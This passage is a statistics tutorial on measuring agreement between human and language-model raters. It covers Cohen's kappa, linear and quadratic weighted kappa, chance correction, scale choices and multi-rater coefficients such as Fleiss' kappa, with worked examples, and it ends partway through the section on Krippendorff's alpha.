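# Kappa and agreement between human and model raters: computing it, reading it, and deciding which raters to keep

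## What kappa measures and why raw agreement is not enough

Kappa is a statistic that measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Medical and social scientists have used it since the 1960s, for example to check whether two psychiatrists who see the same patients make the same diagnoses. Since about 2023, researchers have also used it on ratings by language models, which now do much of the grading in evaluations of AI systems.

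Typically, a team has a few hundred chatbot answers, which several people and one or more language models each mark pass or fail, or score from 1 to 5. Someone then has to decide whether all those marks can go into one average. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which five experts and several models scored the same items. It computed how well each model agreed with the experts and compared the result with the agreement figures for the ten pairs of experts.

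An item is anything that is rated, such as an answer, an essay or an X-ray. A rater is a person or model that assigns a rating to each item. A model rater is a language model in that role, often called an LLM (large language model) judge. A study's evaluation group is all the people and models whose ratings it uses. A rater's rating distribution is the share of items the rater places in each category. For example, a teacher who passes 40 essays out of 100 has a distribution of 40% pass and 60% fail.

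The obvious measure is observed agreement (Po), the share of items on which two raters give the same rating. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) note in *Reliability without Validity* that the established benchmarks for model raters still use this kind of raw match as their headline figure. It is easy to understand but can be worthless, as an artificial example in the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* shows. Of 100 subjects, Observer A answers "yes" for 20 and "no" for 80. Observer B also answers "yes" for 20, and agrees with A on 80 subjects. Observer C answers "no" every time without looking and also agrees with A on 80 subjects, so B and C are equally good when judged by raw agreement.

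### Building the coefficient

Jacob Cohen, a psychologist, proposed a way round this in 1960, in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (a nominal scale is a set of categories with no order to them). Suppose that a human and a model each rate 100 answers pass or fail, with this result:

| | Model: pass | Model: fail | Human's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: pass** | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| **Human: fail** | 15 | 45 | 60 |
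| **Model's total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on the 35 answers that both pass and the 45 that both fail, so Po = 0.80.

The next step is to calculate chance agreement, written Pe, which is the agreement expected if the two raters worked independently. The human passes 40% of the answers and the model passes 50%. Independent raters with these pass rates would both pass an answer 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 of the time and both fail it 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 of the time, so Pe = 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50.

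The raters therefore beat chance by 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. That difference is hard to read by itself, because the room for improvement varies from study to study. Here even perfect raters could beat chance by only 0.50, and with a Pe of 0.80 they could beat it by only 0.20. So Cohen divided by the room available:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 0.6 means that the agreement between the human and the model is 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. People often misread it as meaning that the two agree on 60% of the answers for reasons other than chance.

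If the raters agree on everything, Po and kappa are both 1. If they agree exactly as often as chance predicts, kappa is 0. This is the case for Observers A and C, whose Po and Pe are both 0.80. A and B have the same Po but a Pe of 0.68, so their kappa is 0.375. Kappa is negative when raters agree less often than chance predicts. If all the model's verdicts in the table were reversed, Po would fall to 0.20 while Pe stayed at 0.50, and kappa would be −0.60.

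Kappa cannot go below −1. Its lowest possible value is −Pe / (1 − Pe), which occurs when the raters never agree, and Pe cannot exceed 0.50 for such raters. The University of York page gives this formula correctly but wrongly concludes that kappa can take any negative value. Kappa is undefined if both raters put every item in the same single category, because Pe is then 1 and the formula divides zero by zero.

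With more categories, Pe is still a sum of products, one for each category. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, give a made-up example with 200 cases and three categories. One rater's distribution is 60%, 30% and 10%, and the other's is 65%, 25% and 10%. Chance agreement is 0.39 + 0.075 + 0.01 = 0.475, observed agreement is 0.70, and kappa is 0.225 / 0.525, or 0.429. This calculation counts every disagreement equally, however far apart the two categories are. That makes it a poor fit for a scale of 1 to 5, where the usual remedy is weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

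### What "chance" assumes

Cohen's chance baseline keeps each rater's own distribution of ratings and removes only the link between the two sets, rather than treating each rating as a coin flip. Suppose you write the model's 50 passes and 50 fails on 100 cards, shuffle them, and deal one to each answer, leaving the human's ratings in place. On average, the cards will match the human's ratings on 50 of the 100 answers, so Pe is 0.5.

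*Beyond kappa*, a review of agreement measures by Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), explains that Cohen was extending an index Scott had published in 1955. Scott's index assumes that both raters share one distribution. For the table above, that distribution would be 45% pass and 55% fail, so Pe would be 0.505 instead of 0.50, and the coefficient 0.596 instead of 0.60. The difference is small here but larger when the raters' distributions are far apart.

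Because Pe depends on the rating distributions, correcting a raw percentage for chance requires knowing them. The University of York page cites a 1990 review by Barrett and colleagues, in which a panel judged whether a series of caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of panel members agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of the cases. If each member called half the operations appropriate, independent ratings would match 50% of the time, and kappa would be 0.65 for the best pair and 0.20 for the worst. If each member called 80% of them appropriate, independent ratings would match 68% of the time, and the same pairs would have kappas of 0.45 and −0.25, the latter below chance. Barrett and colleagues gave the percentages without the distributions, so readers could not tell how the agreement compared with chance.

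Pe is the agreement that two unconnected raters with these distributions would reach. It does not estimate how much guessing went on. Kappa compares the pair's 80 agreements with a baseline of 50, but no one could identify 50 particular answers on which the two agreed by accident. A human and a model may both fail an answer because it is plainly wrong, with no luck involved. I think it is therefore correct to object that raters do not label at random, though the objection doesn't stop Pe from being a useful reference point. The baseline causes the most trouble when nearly all items belong in one category, which a later section covers.

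In practice, the correction for chance is often about as large as in the worked table. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used model raters on medical tasks. One of these, by Yao and colleagues, found raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a model labelled chatbot responses for rubric violations. The model agreed with the people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). Solving for chance agreement gives about 0.54 in both comparisons.

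Larger gaps between raw agreement and kappa deserve some suspicion. Norman and colleagues tested 21 model raters on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which raters choose the better of two chatbot answers or call a tie. Raw match ranged from 0.79 to 0.85, while kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the difference to chance, but their estimate of chance agreement, about one third, is too low to explain it. A Po of 0.85 with a Pe of one third gives a kappa of about 0.78, and they report 0.48. Much of the gap probably arises because their raw match leaves out every comparison that the humans called a tie, whereas their kappa appears to include ties as a third category. Their advice to report kappa next to the raw figure is still good, provided that both cover the same items.

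### Why kappa cannot settle who is wrong

Kappa doesn't assume that either rater is correct. Swapping the labels "human" and "model" in the table makes the 5 and the 15 change places but leaves Po at 0.80, Pe at 0.50, and kappa at 0.60. A low kappa between a person and a model is therefore evidence of a problem with one or both of them, and reading it as evidence against the model requires the additional assumption that the person is right.

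The table shows which way the raters disagree, and kappa does not. Of the 20 disagreements, 15 are answers that the model passed and the human failed, so either the model is lenient or the human is harsh. The difference in their pass rates also limits how high kappa can go. A rater who passes 40 answers and a rater who passes 50 can agree on at most 90, which caps their kappa at 0.80. Comparing the raters' distributions takes a minute and often explains most of a low kappa. Banerjee and colleagues recommend that any study of agreement begin with this comparison, and they cite Zwick's 1988 argument that researchers should investigate such differences and not simply correct for them.

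For the same reason, a model has a separate agreement score with each person or panel, and these scores can differ widely. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's scores for 1,600 summaries with two sets of human ratings of the same summaries. The model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Noise among the crowdworkers does not explain the gap, since their combined ratings were reliable. The experts also predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model did.

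### Correlation, accuracy and repeatability

Narayanan's figures are correlations, not kappas. A correlation measures whether two raters' scores rise and fall together, and so whether they put the items in much the same order. Suppose a human gives four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the two raters agree on no essay and kappa is −0.23.

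Whether that matters depends on how the ratings are used. A model that is always one point too strict will still rank a set of systems correctly, but it will fail people who should have passed. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore reports correlations for ranking systems, which is the benchmark's purpose, and kappa for the pass/fail decision. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 model raters reached a correlation of 0.80 with human ratings, but only 27 of those 36 also passed a comparison based on kappa. Banerjee and colleagues point out a related flaw in the chi-square test, an older tool for tables like the one above. It measures association of any kind, so reversing all the model's verdicts leaves chi-square unchanged.

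Accuracy is the share of items on which a rater matches a known correct answer. It equals observed agreement only when we treat a particular human rater's answers as the truth, a case that *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) describes. Kappa is then a chance-corrected accuracy, which weather forecasters call the Heidke skill index. Otherwise, agreement and accuracy are different measures. In the worked table, exactly one rater is right on each of the 20 disputed items. On each of the other 80, both are right or both are wrong, and we cannot determine which from any statistic computed from the table.

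Even when researchers treat human ratings as the truth, they have to choose whose ratings to use. Li and colleagues describe a model rater that matched at least one expert on 83% of items but matched the majority of the experts on only 51%.

That leaves repeatability, a rater's agreement with itself when it rates the same items again. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) included duplicate questions in the set shown to human raters. The raters gave the same rating both times in 82% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. It would be odd to expect a model to agree with these raters much better than they agree with themselves.

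Model raters vary more. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran each model three times on the same MT-Bench items, and Qwen 3, the most consistent model, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Part of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's output. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, found that the temperature it used accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the model. Lowering the temperature makes a model look more dependable with no trade-off.

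Repeatability does not make a model right. Norman and colleagues found that a small version of Qwen 3, run at temperature 0, had a repeatability of 0.992, the highest of any model they tested for it. The same model was also the most biased of all 21 by the order of the answers in a pair. They showed it each pair in both orders, so an unbiased rater would have chosen the first answer half the time, but this model's rate was 19 percentage points away from that. Most of the essay graders also gave dependable scores from a single run, yet the audit found them "precise about scores that are wrong in a judge-specific direction". Averaging more runs of such a model reduces the random variation in its score but does not remove the bias.

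## Computing weighted kappa for ordinal ratings

To give partial credit for near misses, Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, replaced the simple count of disagreements with a weighted one.

The researcher first assigns a weight to every pair of categories, which is the cost of that disagreement. Identical ratings cost 0, and worse disagreements cost more. Then:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / expected weighted disagreement)

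The observed weighted disagreement is the weight assigned to the two raters' pair of ratings for each item, averaged over all items. The expected weighted disagreement is the average weight under the same chance baseline as in Pe. If every disagreement has a weight of 1, the formula gives Cohen's original, unweighted kappa.

The weights can follow any judgment about which disagreements matter. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of psychiatric diagnosis, where a clinician would probably worry more about a patient whom one rater calls neurotic and another psychotic than about a split between neurosis and personality disorder. For ordinal scales, though, nearly everyone uses one of two standard sets. Both depend only on the number of steps between category i and category j:

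linear weight = |i − j|

quadratic weight = (i − j)²

On a scale of 1 to 5, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts four times as much as a disagreement between 1 and 2 under linear weights, and sixteen times as much under quadratic weights.

Many programs divide these costs by the largest one, so they run from 0 to 1, and some then subtract the result from 1 to get a credit. Two ratings one point apart on a five-point scale earn a credit of 0.75 with linear weights and 0.94 with quadratic weights. Costs and credits give the same kappa if each is used in its own formula, but they are easy to mix up. Warrens (2012), in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*, defines the coefficient with costs but then prints 0.84 and 0.62 as the observed and expected disagreement in an example, although both figures are credits. Putting them into the formula for costs gives −0.35 instead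 of the correct 0.579.

### A three-point example

Suppose a human and a model each score 100 answers from 1 to 3:

| | Model: 1 | Model: 2 | Model: 3 | Human's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: 1** | 20 | 8 | 2 | 30 |
| **Human: 2** | 6 | 24 | 10 | 40 |
| **Human: 3** | 0 | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| **Model's total** | 26 | 38 | 36 | 100 |

They give the same score to 20 + 24 + 24 = 68 answers. Chance agreement is 0.30 × 0.26 + 0.40 × 0.38 + 0.30 × 0.36 = 0.338, so unweighted kappa is (0.68 − 0.338) / (1 − 0.338) = 0.52.

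For the weighted versions, we need to know how far apart the scores are. The number of answers that chance would put in a cell is its row total times its column total, divided by 100. For example, independent raters with these distributions would produce 30 × 36 / 100 = 10.8 answers with a 1 from the human and a 3 from the model. Adding up the cells at each distance gives:

| Steps apart | Observed answers | Expected by chance | Linear weight | Quadratic weight |
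|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 33.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 47.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 18.6 | 2 | 4 |

With linear weights, the observed weighted disagreement is 30 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 34 and the expected weighted disagreement is 47.6 × 1 + 18.6 × 2 = 84.8, so linear kappa is 1 − 34 / 84.8 = 0.60. These are totals for 100 answers, but averages would give the same kappa.

With quadratic weights, the observed weighted disagreement is 30 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 38 and the expected weighted disagreement is 47.6 × 1 + 18.6 × 4 = 122, so quadratic kappa is 1 − 38 / 122 = 0.69.

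The same ratings therefore yield 0.52, 0.60 or 0.69, depending on the weights. Quadratic weights give the highest value because they count two-step disagreements most heavily relative to one-step ones, and the human and the model are two steps apart on only 2 answers, against 18.6 expected by chance.

The spread can be wider in real data. The University of York page has a table in which a general practitioner and a health visitor each rated the health of 366 patients as poor, fair, good or excellent. Kappa is 0.13 unweighted, 0.23 with linear weights and 0.35 with quadratic weights. Weighting has less room to raise kappa when raters agree more closely. In *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), two people rated the quality of test questions, and their kappa was 0.836 unweighted and 0.903 with quadratic weights.

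A rise of this kind is weak evidence that the raters are good. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) compared a Llama model's scores for code review comments with human scores, on scales of 1 to 10. Unweighted kappa was 0.85 for relevance, 0.76 for conciseness and 0.64 for clarity, and quadratic weights raised all three substantially, "as expected". Weighted kappa exceeds unweighted kappa whenever the raters' disagreements are milder, on average, than those expected by chance, which is true of almost any two raters who have read the same instructions. In the three-point table, the average disagreement has a quadratic weight of 38 / 32 = 1.19, and the average chance disagreement has a weight of 122 / 66.2 = 1.84.

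### A model that is always one point lower

Suppose a human gives the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally often, and the model always scores one point lower. The previous section used four such essays to show that a correlation of 1 can occur alongside an unweighted kappa of −0.23. Here are the weighted kappa values.

The human's and model's scores are one step apart on every item, so the average observed disagreement is 1 under both sets of weights. The expected disagreement is the average over all sixteen pairings of the human's four scores with the model's four. It is 1.5 with linear weights, which use the distance between scores, and 3.5 with quadratic weights, which use the squared distance. Linear kappa is 1 − 1 / 1.5 = 0.33, and quadratic kappa is 1 − 1 / 3.5 = 0.71.

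The human and the model do not agree on the score of a single essay, yet their quadratic kappa is 0.71, a value many researchers would happily report. If the pass mark is 3, the human passes 75% of the essays and the model only 50%. Quadratic weights give a lot of credit for putting the essays in the right order and penalize a small, constant error only lightly, so a high value does not guarantee that the scores match.

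An equivalent formula makes the reason plain. It appears in RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for a program that checks automated essay scoring:

quadratic kappa = 2 × covariance / (human's variance + model's variance + squared difference in means)

Variance measures how widely a rater's scores spread, and covariance measures how much the two raters' scores move together. In the example, both variances and the covariance are 1.25, and the means differ by 1, so kappa is 2.5 / (2.5 + 1) = 0.71. If the two raters had the same mean and variance, kappa would equal their ordinary correlation. The raters in the three-point table nearly meet this condition, with means of 2.0 and 2.1, and their correlation is also 0.69.

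The formula distinguishes a model that misorders the items from one that is only strict, provided you look at the means along with kappa. A constant error like the one above is easy to fix by adding a point to the model's scores.

It also shows how much the result depends on the items, even when the model makes the same mistake on all of them. If the human gives only 3s and 4s, equally often, and the model is again one point lower, quadratic kappa falls from 0.71 to 0.33. If the human uses every score from 2 to 10 equally often and the model is still one point lower, kappa is 0.93.

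Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, studied what happens when developers tune a scoring model to maximise kappa. They note that the observed weighted disagreement is the squared error of the model's scores, and they solve the problem exactly for a linear model. The predictions that maximise kappa are those that minimise squared error, stretched away from the mean by a factor of 1 / kappa. At this maximum, kappa equals the correlation.

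For instance, if the best achievable correlation is 0.7, the stretch factor is 1.43. Stretching raises quadratic kappa from 0.66 to 0.70, but it also raises the squared error from 51% to 60% of the variance in the human scores. A model tuned on quadratic kappa will therefore give more extreme scores and larger errors on average than one tuned for accuracy. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on whether anyone needs scores at the top and bottom of the scale.

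### The link to the intraclass correlation

The main theoretical argument for quadratic weights is that quadratic kappa can be interpreted as an intraclass correlation, as Fleiss and Cohen showed in 1973. Researchers had long used this measure of reliability for numerical measurements such as blood pressure. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between the raters or random error. On this interpretation, a quadratic kappa of 0.69 for the three-point table means that about 69% of the variation comes from real differences between the answers.

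This result concerns one of several kinds of intraclass correlation. According to Banerjee and colleagues, that kind assumes that both the items and the two raters are random samples from larger populations, so a constant difference between the raters counts as error. Another common kind ignores constant differences and would equal 1 for the model that is always one point lower. If a paper reports only "the intraclass correlation", it's worth checking which kind that is before comparing it with a quadratic kappa.

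The intraclass correlation and quadratic kappa are close but not equal in small samples. With 100 essays in the one-point-lower example, the intraclass correlation is 0.716 and quadratic kappa is 0.714. With only four essays, they are 0.77 and 0.71.

The assumption about raters matters more when one of them is a model. It is reasonable to treat two teachers as a sample of teachers and to expect other pairs to agree about as well. A particular human and a particular version of a model are not a sample from any similarly clear population. Quadratic kappa still describes how well those two agree on those items, but it gives little reason to expect the same agreement with a different model or person.

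### How the number of categories changes the value

In *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*, Brenner and Kliebsch (1996) found that quadratic kappa tends to rise with the number of categories under a broad range of conditions, and that linear kappa is less sensitive to that number.

An idealised case shows how much the number of categories can affect kappa. Suppose two raters' impressions of item quality follow the same normal distribution and correlate at 0.8. If each rater passes the better half of the items and fails the rest, kappa is 0.59 with or without weights, because two categories can only be one step apart. If they record the same impressions on finer and finer scales, unweighted kappa falls towards 0 because exact matches become rare, while linear kappa approaches 0.55 and quadratic kappa approaches 0.80.

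A team that changes its rubric from three points to ten should expect quadratic kappa to go up because of the finer scale alone, even though the raters are no better at judging quality. A quadratic kappa of 0.80 on a ten-point scale is therefore not clearly better than 0.70 on a three-point scale.

Merging categories has the reverse effect. Merging scores 2 and 3 in the three-point table gives a kappa of 0.604, and merging 1 and 2 instead gives 0.595. Either merge raises unweighted kappa from 0.52, lowers quadratic kappa from 0.69, and leaves linear kappa close to its original 0.60.

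Linear kappa is stable because it is a weighted average of the kappas you get by cutting the scale in two at each possible point, as Warrens explains, building on work by Vanbelle and Albert. The three-point scale has two such cuts, and the average of their kappas, each weighted by its denominator, is 0.599. Linear kappa is therefore roughly how well the raters would agree on pass or fail, averaged over all the places where you could put the pass mark.

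The health ratings on the University of York page follow the same pattern. Merging poor with fair and good with excellent raises unweighted kappa from 0.13 to 0.31. Linear kappa, which starts at 0.23, rises less, and quadratic kappa, which starts at 0.35, falls slightly. According to the page, merging raises unweighted kappa only when raters tend to confuse neighbouring categories. When mistakes are spread across all categories, merging tends to lower it. In a survey question about coughing, for example, merging "no" with "don't know" raised raw agreement from 73% to 78% but lowered kappa from 0.41 to 0.39.

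Longer scales also need more items. Banerjee and colleagues cite simulations by Fleiss and Cicchetti, who found that the standard formula for a confidence interval around weighted kappa needs at least 16k² items for a scale with k categories, which is 144 items for three categories, 400 for five and 1,600 for ten. The human check in *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* used 100 comments and ten-point scales. With a sample of that size, it is better to use the bootstrap, which means drawing new samples from the items many times, recomputing kappa for each and reporting the range. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, prefer the bootstrap to the formulas even for pass/fail ratings.

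### Linear or quadratic?

Quadratic weights are the usual choice. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a research review, found that quadratic kappa was the most common measure in the studies it collected. Using it therefore makes it easier for readers to compare a new essay-scoring model with older ones. Quadratic weights also suit cases where large errors do most of the harm. If two teachers differ by one point on an essay, they need not discuss it, but if they differ by four, one of them has misread the essay or the rubric.

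Warrens argues against quadratic kappa. He proved that, on a scale with an odd number of categories, quadratic kappa does not depend on how many items both raters put in the middle category if one rater's distribution is symmetrical. A symmetrical distribution means that the rater uses the top category as often as the bottom one, the second as often as the second-last, and so on.

The three-point table meets this condition, because the human gives 30 ones and 30 threes. If we delete the 24 answers that both raters scored 2, raw agreement falls from 68% to 58%, unweighted kappa from 0.52 to 0.34, and linear kappa from 0.60 to 0.53. Quadratic kappa stays exactly the same, at 0.69. It would also stay the same if we added 900 more answers that both raters scored 2, which would raise raw agreement to 97%.

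When one rater's scores average to the midpoint, the expected quadratic disagreement is the sum of both raters' squared distances from the midpoint. Here, the human's squared distances total 60 and the model's total 62, so the expected disagreement is 122. An answer that both raters score at the midpoint adds nothing to either total or to the observed disagreement of 38.

A more extreme example from Warrens compares two five-point tables of 60 items each. The raters never agree in the first table and agree on 57% of the items in the second, but quadratic kappa is 0 for both. Linear kappa is −0.126 for the first and 0.256 for the second. Warrens concludes that anyone who wants a single number for an ordinal scale should use linear weights.

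The intraclass reading partly justifies giving raters no credit for extra 2s. If the aim is to tell good items from bad ones, two raters who both give a 2 to nearly everything have shown very little. This justification fails if readers take kappa as a measure of agreement, which is how most papers present it. Warrens also cites Graham and Jackson, who pointed out in 1993 that quadratic kappa behaves more like a measure of association and can be high when exact agreement is low, as with the model that is always one point lower.

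Linear and quadratic weights both treat the steps between adjacent categories as equal, which may not be true of an ordinal scale. Vaughn and Justice mention the complaint that the gap between a 1 and a 2 on an essay may differ from the gap between a 4 and a 5. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, likewise warns that the fixed quadratic penalty may not reflect what the rubric's levels mean. Suppose that 1 and 2 are both fails on a five-point rubric and 3 is a pass. Confusing a 2 with a 3 is then a more serious mistake than confusing a 1 with a 2, but either set of weights penalizes the two mistakes equally. Researchers can write their own weights for such a scale, or use a coefficient that relies only on the order of the categories, such as the ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha.

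For a typical rubric of 1 to 5, linear kappa is the safer main statistic to report, because it responds to exact agreement and depends less on the length of the scale. Quadratic kappa is worth adding when earlier work used it, and the report should then also include the two raters' means and their raw agreement. If the scores only matter for whether they reach a single pass mark, unweighted kappa on the pass/fail results is a more direct measure than either weighted kappa.

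### Choices to make before computing

The choice of weights can change kappa by 0.17 in the three-point table and by 0.22 in the York health data, so researchers should make it before they see any ratings. Cohen recommended that a committee of experts set the weights. According to the York page, this probably doesn't happen much, and most people probably use whatever their software offers. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) sets a better example. It had three models score, on a scale of 1 to 5, the reasons that AI trading agents gave for their investments. Before scoring began, it committed to quadratic weights and to the values of kappa at which it would publish a ranking.

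**Scale.** Human and model raters need the same categories with the same meanings, and giving both the same rubric is the surest way to achieve this. If the model has already scored from 1 to 10 and the humans from 1 to 5, someone has to convert one scale to the other, for instance by turning 1 and 2 into 1, 3 and 4 into 2, and so on. The conversion rule also belongs in the plan, because trying several and keeping the one that gives the highest kappa inflates agreement.

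Standardising, or rescaling each rater's scores to the same mean and spread, is the wrong way to solve the problem because it erases any difference in strictness. By the formula above, quadratic kappa then equals the plain correlation, so the model that is always one point lower would score a perfect 1.

Model scores often have decimals because researchers average several runs. Chang and colleagues averaged three runs of one of their models. To compute kappa, they rounded the result to the nearest category and limited it to the range 1 to 5, but they kept the decimals for everything else.

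Rounding can hide an error or exaggerate it. If a model's averages are always 0.4 below the human scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, rounding removes the whole difference and kappa is 1. If they are always 0.6 below, rounding makes every score a full point too low, and quadratic kappa drops to 0.71. Without rounding, RSMTool's formula gives 0.94 and 0.87, which better reflects the 0.2-point difference between the two models. If the decimals will go into the final results, it is better to compute quadratic kappa on the decimals. If users will only see whole numbers, it is better to round first, in the same way as the finished system will.

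Rounding an average score requires a rule for halves. Python's built-in rounding sends them to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2 and 3.5 becomes 4, which few people expect. An average of three whole-number scores never ends in a half, which is a small reason to use three runs rather than two or four.

According to scikit-learn's documentation, its widely used Python function `sklearn.metrics.cohen_kappa_score` applies no weights by default. A paper that reports "Cohen's kappa" for scores of 1 to 5 may well be reporting unweighted kappa by accident.

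The function also uses only the categories that appear in the data, unless the user supplies a full list. If neither rater gives a 3, it treats 2 and 4 as neighbours. The resulting error is often small. If the categories in the three-point table were really 1, 2 and 4, the correct quadratic kappa would be 0.67 instead of 0.69. Labels in words can cause larger errors, because the function sorts them alphabetically. It would compute distances as if "complete" came first, "not complete" second and "partially complete" last. Supplying the full list of categories in the right order prevents both problems.

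When raters score several qualities of each answer, each quality should have its own kappa. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* notes that pooling all the qualities gave its human raters a weighted kappa of 0.59, higher than the average of the kappas for each quality. If most answers score high on relevance and low on completeness, raters will agree beyond chance in the pooled scores merely by knowing which quality they are scoring. Chang and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.72 for the models' total scores, but only 0.20 for their ratings of how well the agents accounted for constraints.

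Linear and quadratic weights make sense only if the categories have a natural order, from worse to better or from less to more. The York page's question about coughing had the answers "yes", "no" and "don't know", which have no such order. Linear kappa for that table is 0.34, 0.42 or 0.45, depending on which answer you list in the middle. Unweighted kappa is 0.41 in any order.

In the drug-discovery evaluation, raters judged whether an AI assistant had stayed within its intended scope, choosing "below target", "on target" or "above target". These options don't run from worst to best, because the best rating is in the middle and the other two are opposite ways to fail. Ordinal weights penalize disagreement most when one rater chooses "below" and another "above", although both think the assistant got it wrong. The paper acknowledges that an ordinally weighted kappa is "not strictly appropriate"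 here and reports it only for completeness. Alternatives would be to use unweighted kappa, or to merge the two failures, as the researchers do in their later analysis, and compute kappa for "on target" against everything else.

Verdicts such as "cannot assess" raise the same difficulty. Coding them as 0.5, between "not met" at 0 and "met" at 1, treats a refusal to judge as a judgment that the criterion was half met. For such ratings, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend either stating how the three verdicts were reduced to two categories or keeping all three and publishing the full table of weights.

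## Measuring agreement in a group of three or more raters

Cohen's kappa, weighted or not, compares two raters. A group of R raters contains R(R − 1)/2 pairs, so five raters make 10 pairs. To get one figure for the whole group, researchers either average the kappas of all the pairs or use a coefficient built for groups, usually Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha.

A small example is enough to compare them. Two people and a model each pass or fail ten answers:

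| Number of answers | Human A | Human B | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | pass | pass | pass |
| 3 | pass | pass | fail |
| 3 | fail | fail | fail |

### The average over all pairs

The simplest method, proposed by R. J. Light in 1971, is to compute Cohen's kappa for every pair of raters and take the mean. Humans A and B always agree, so their kappa is 1. Each agrees with the model on seven answers out of ten. The humans pass 70% of the answers and the model passes 40%, so Pe is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46, and kappa is 0.24 / 0.54 = 0.44. The mean of 1, 0.44 and 0.44 is 0.63.

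A variant averages Po and Pe over the pairs first and applies the kappa formula once:

group kappa = (mean Po − mean Pe) / (1 − mean Pe) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

Statisticians call this Conger's kappa, after *Integration and generalization of kappas for multiple raters* (Conger, 1980), which put the earlier coefficients for groups in a common form. If two raters both pass every answer, their kappa is undefined and so is any plain mean that includes it, but Conger's kappa is still defined as long as some other pair has a Pe below 1. Both the plain mean and Conger's kappa can use weighted disagreements for ordinal scales.

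### Fleiss' kappa

Joseph Fleiss published his coefficient in the same year as Light. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, give the formulas in full. For each item, we find the share of rater pairs that agree. If x raters out of R chose a given category, they form x(x − 1)/2 agreeing pairs, so:

agreement on one item = sum of x(x − 1) over all categories / (R(R − 1))

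Po is the average of this share over all items. Pe is the sum of the squared proportions of ratings in each category, pooled across all raters.

In the example, the raters are unanimous on seven answers, each of which scores 1. The other three answers each have two passes and one fail, so each scores (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (3 × 2) = 1/3. Po is therefore (7 + 1) / 10 = 0.80. Of the 30 ratings, 18 are passes, so Pe is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Fleiss' kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58.

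Fleiss' kappa uses the same observed agreement as Conger's kappa and differs only in the chance term. Despite its name, it extends Scott's index, which assumes that all raters share one distribution of ratings, rather than Cohen's kappa. Differences in strictness between raters therefore lower Fleiss' kappa more than Conger's, and Fleiss' kappa is never higher than Conger's on the same complete set of ratings.

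Pooling also discards which rater gave each answer. *Rating experiments in forestry*, a study of agreement on which trees to mark, shows that for yes/no ratings Fleiss' kappa depends only on how many "yes" marks each item received. In the actual table, the two humans agree perfectly and the model is the lone dissenter on all three disputed answers. If A, B and the model had each been the lone dissenter on one of them, the counts would be identical and Fleiss' kappa would still be 0.58, but every pair would also have a kappa of 0.58.

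All of these coefficients measure agreement between pairs of raters, which is a weaker standard than unanimity. *Measures of Agreement with Multiple Raters* (Moss, 2024) compares them with Hubert's kappa, which counts an item as agreed only if every rater gives it the same rating. In Fleiss' original data, six psychiatrists diagnosed each of 30 patients, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.43. Hubert's kappa was 0.17, because all six gave the same diagnosis for only five patients. Hubert's kappa is the more relevant measure for a team that plans to keep only unanimous ratings.

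### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff developed alpha for content analysis, in which several people sort texts into categories. It has the same form as weighted kappa:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The researcher chooses a distance between each pair of categories. The nominal distance is 0 for a match and 1 for anything else. The interval distance is the squared difference between the scores, as in quadratic weights. The ordinal distance uses only the order of the categories and how often the raters used them:

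ordinal distance between c and k = (number of ratings from c to k inclusive − half the ratings in c and k)²

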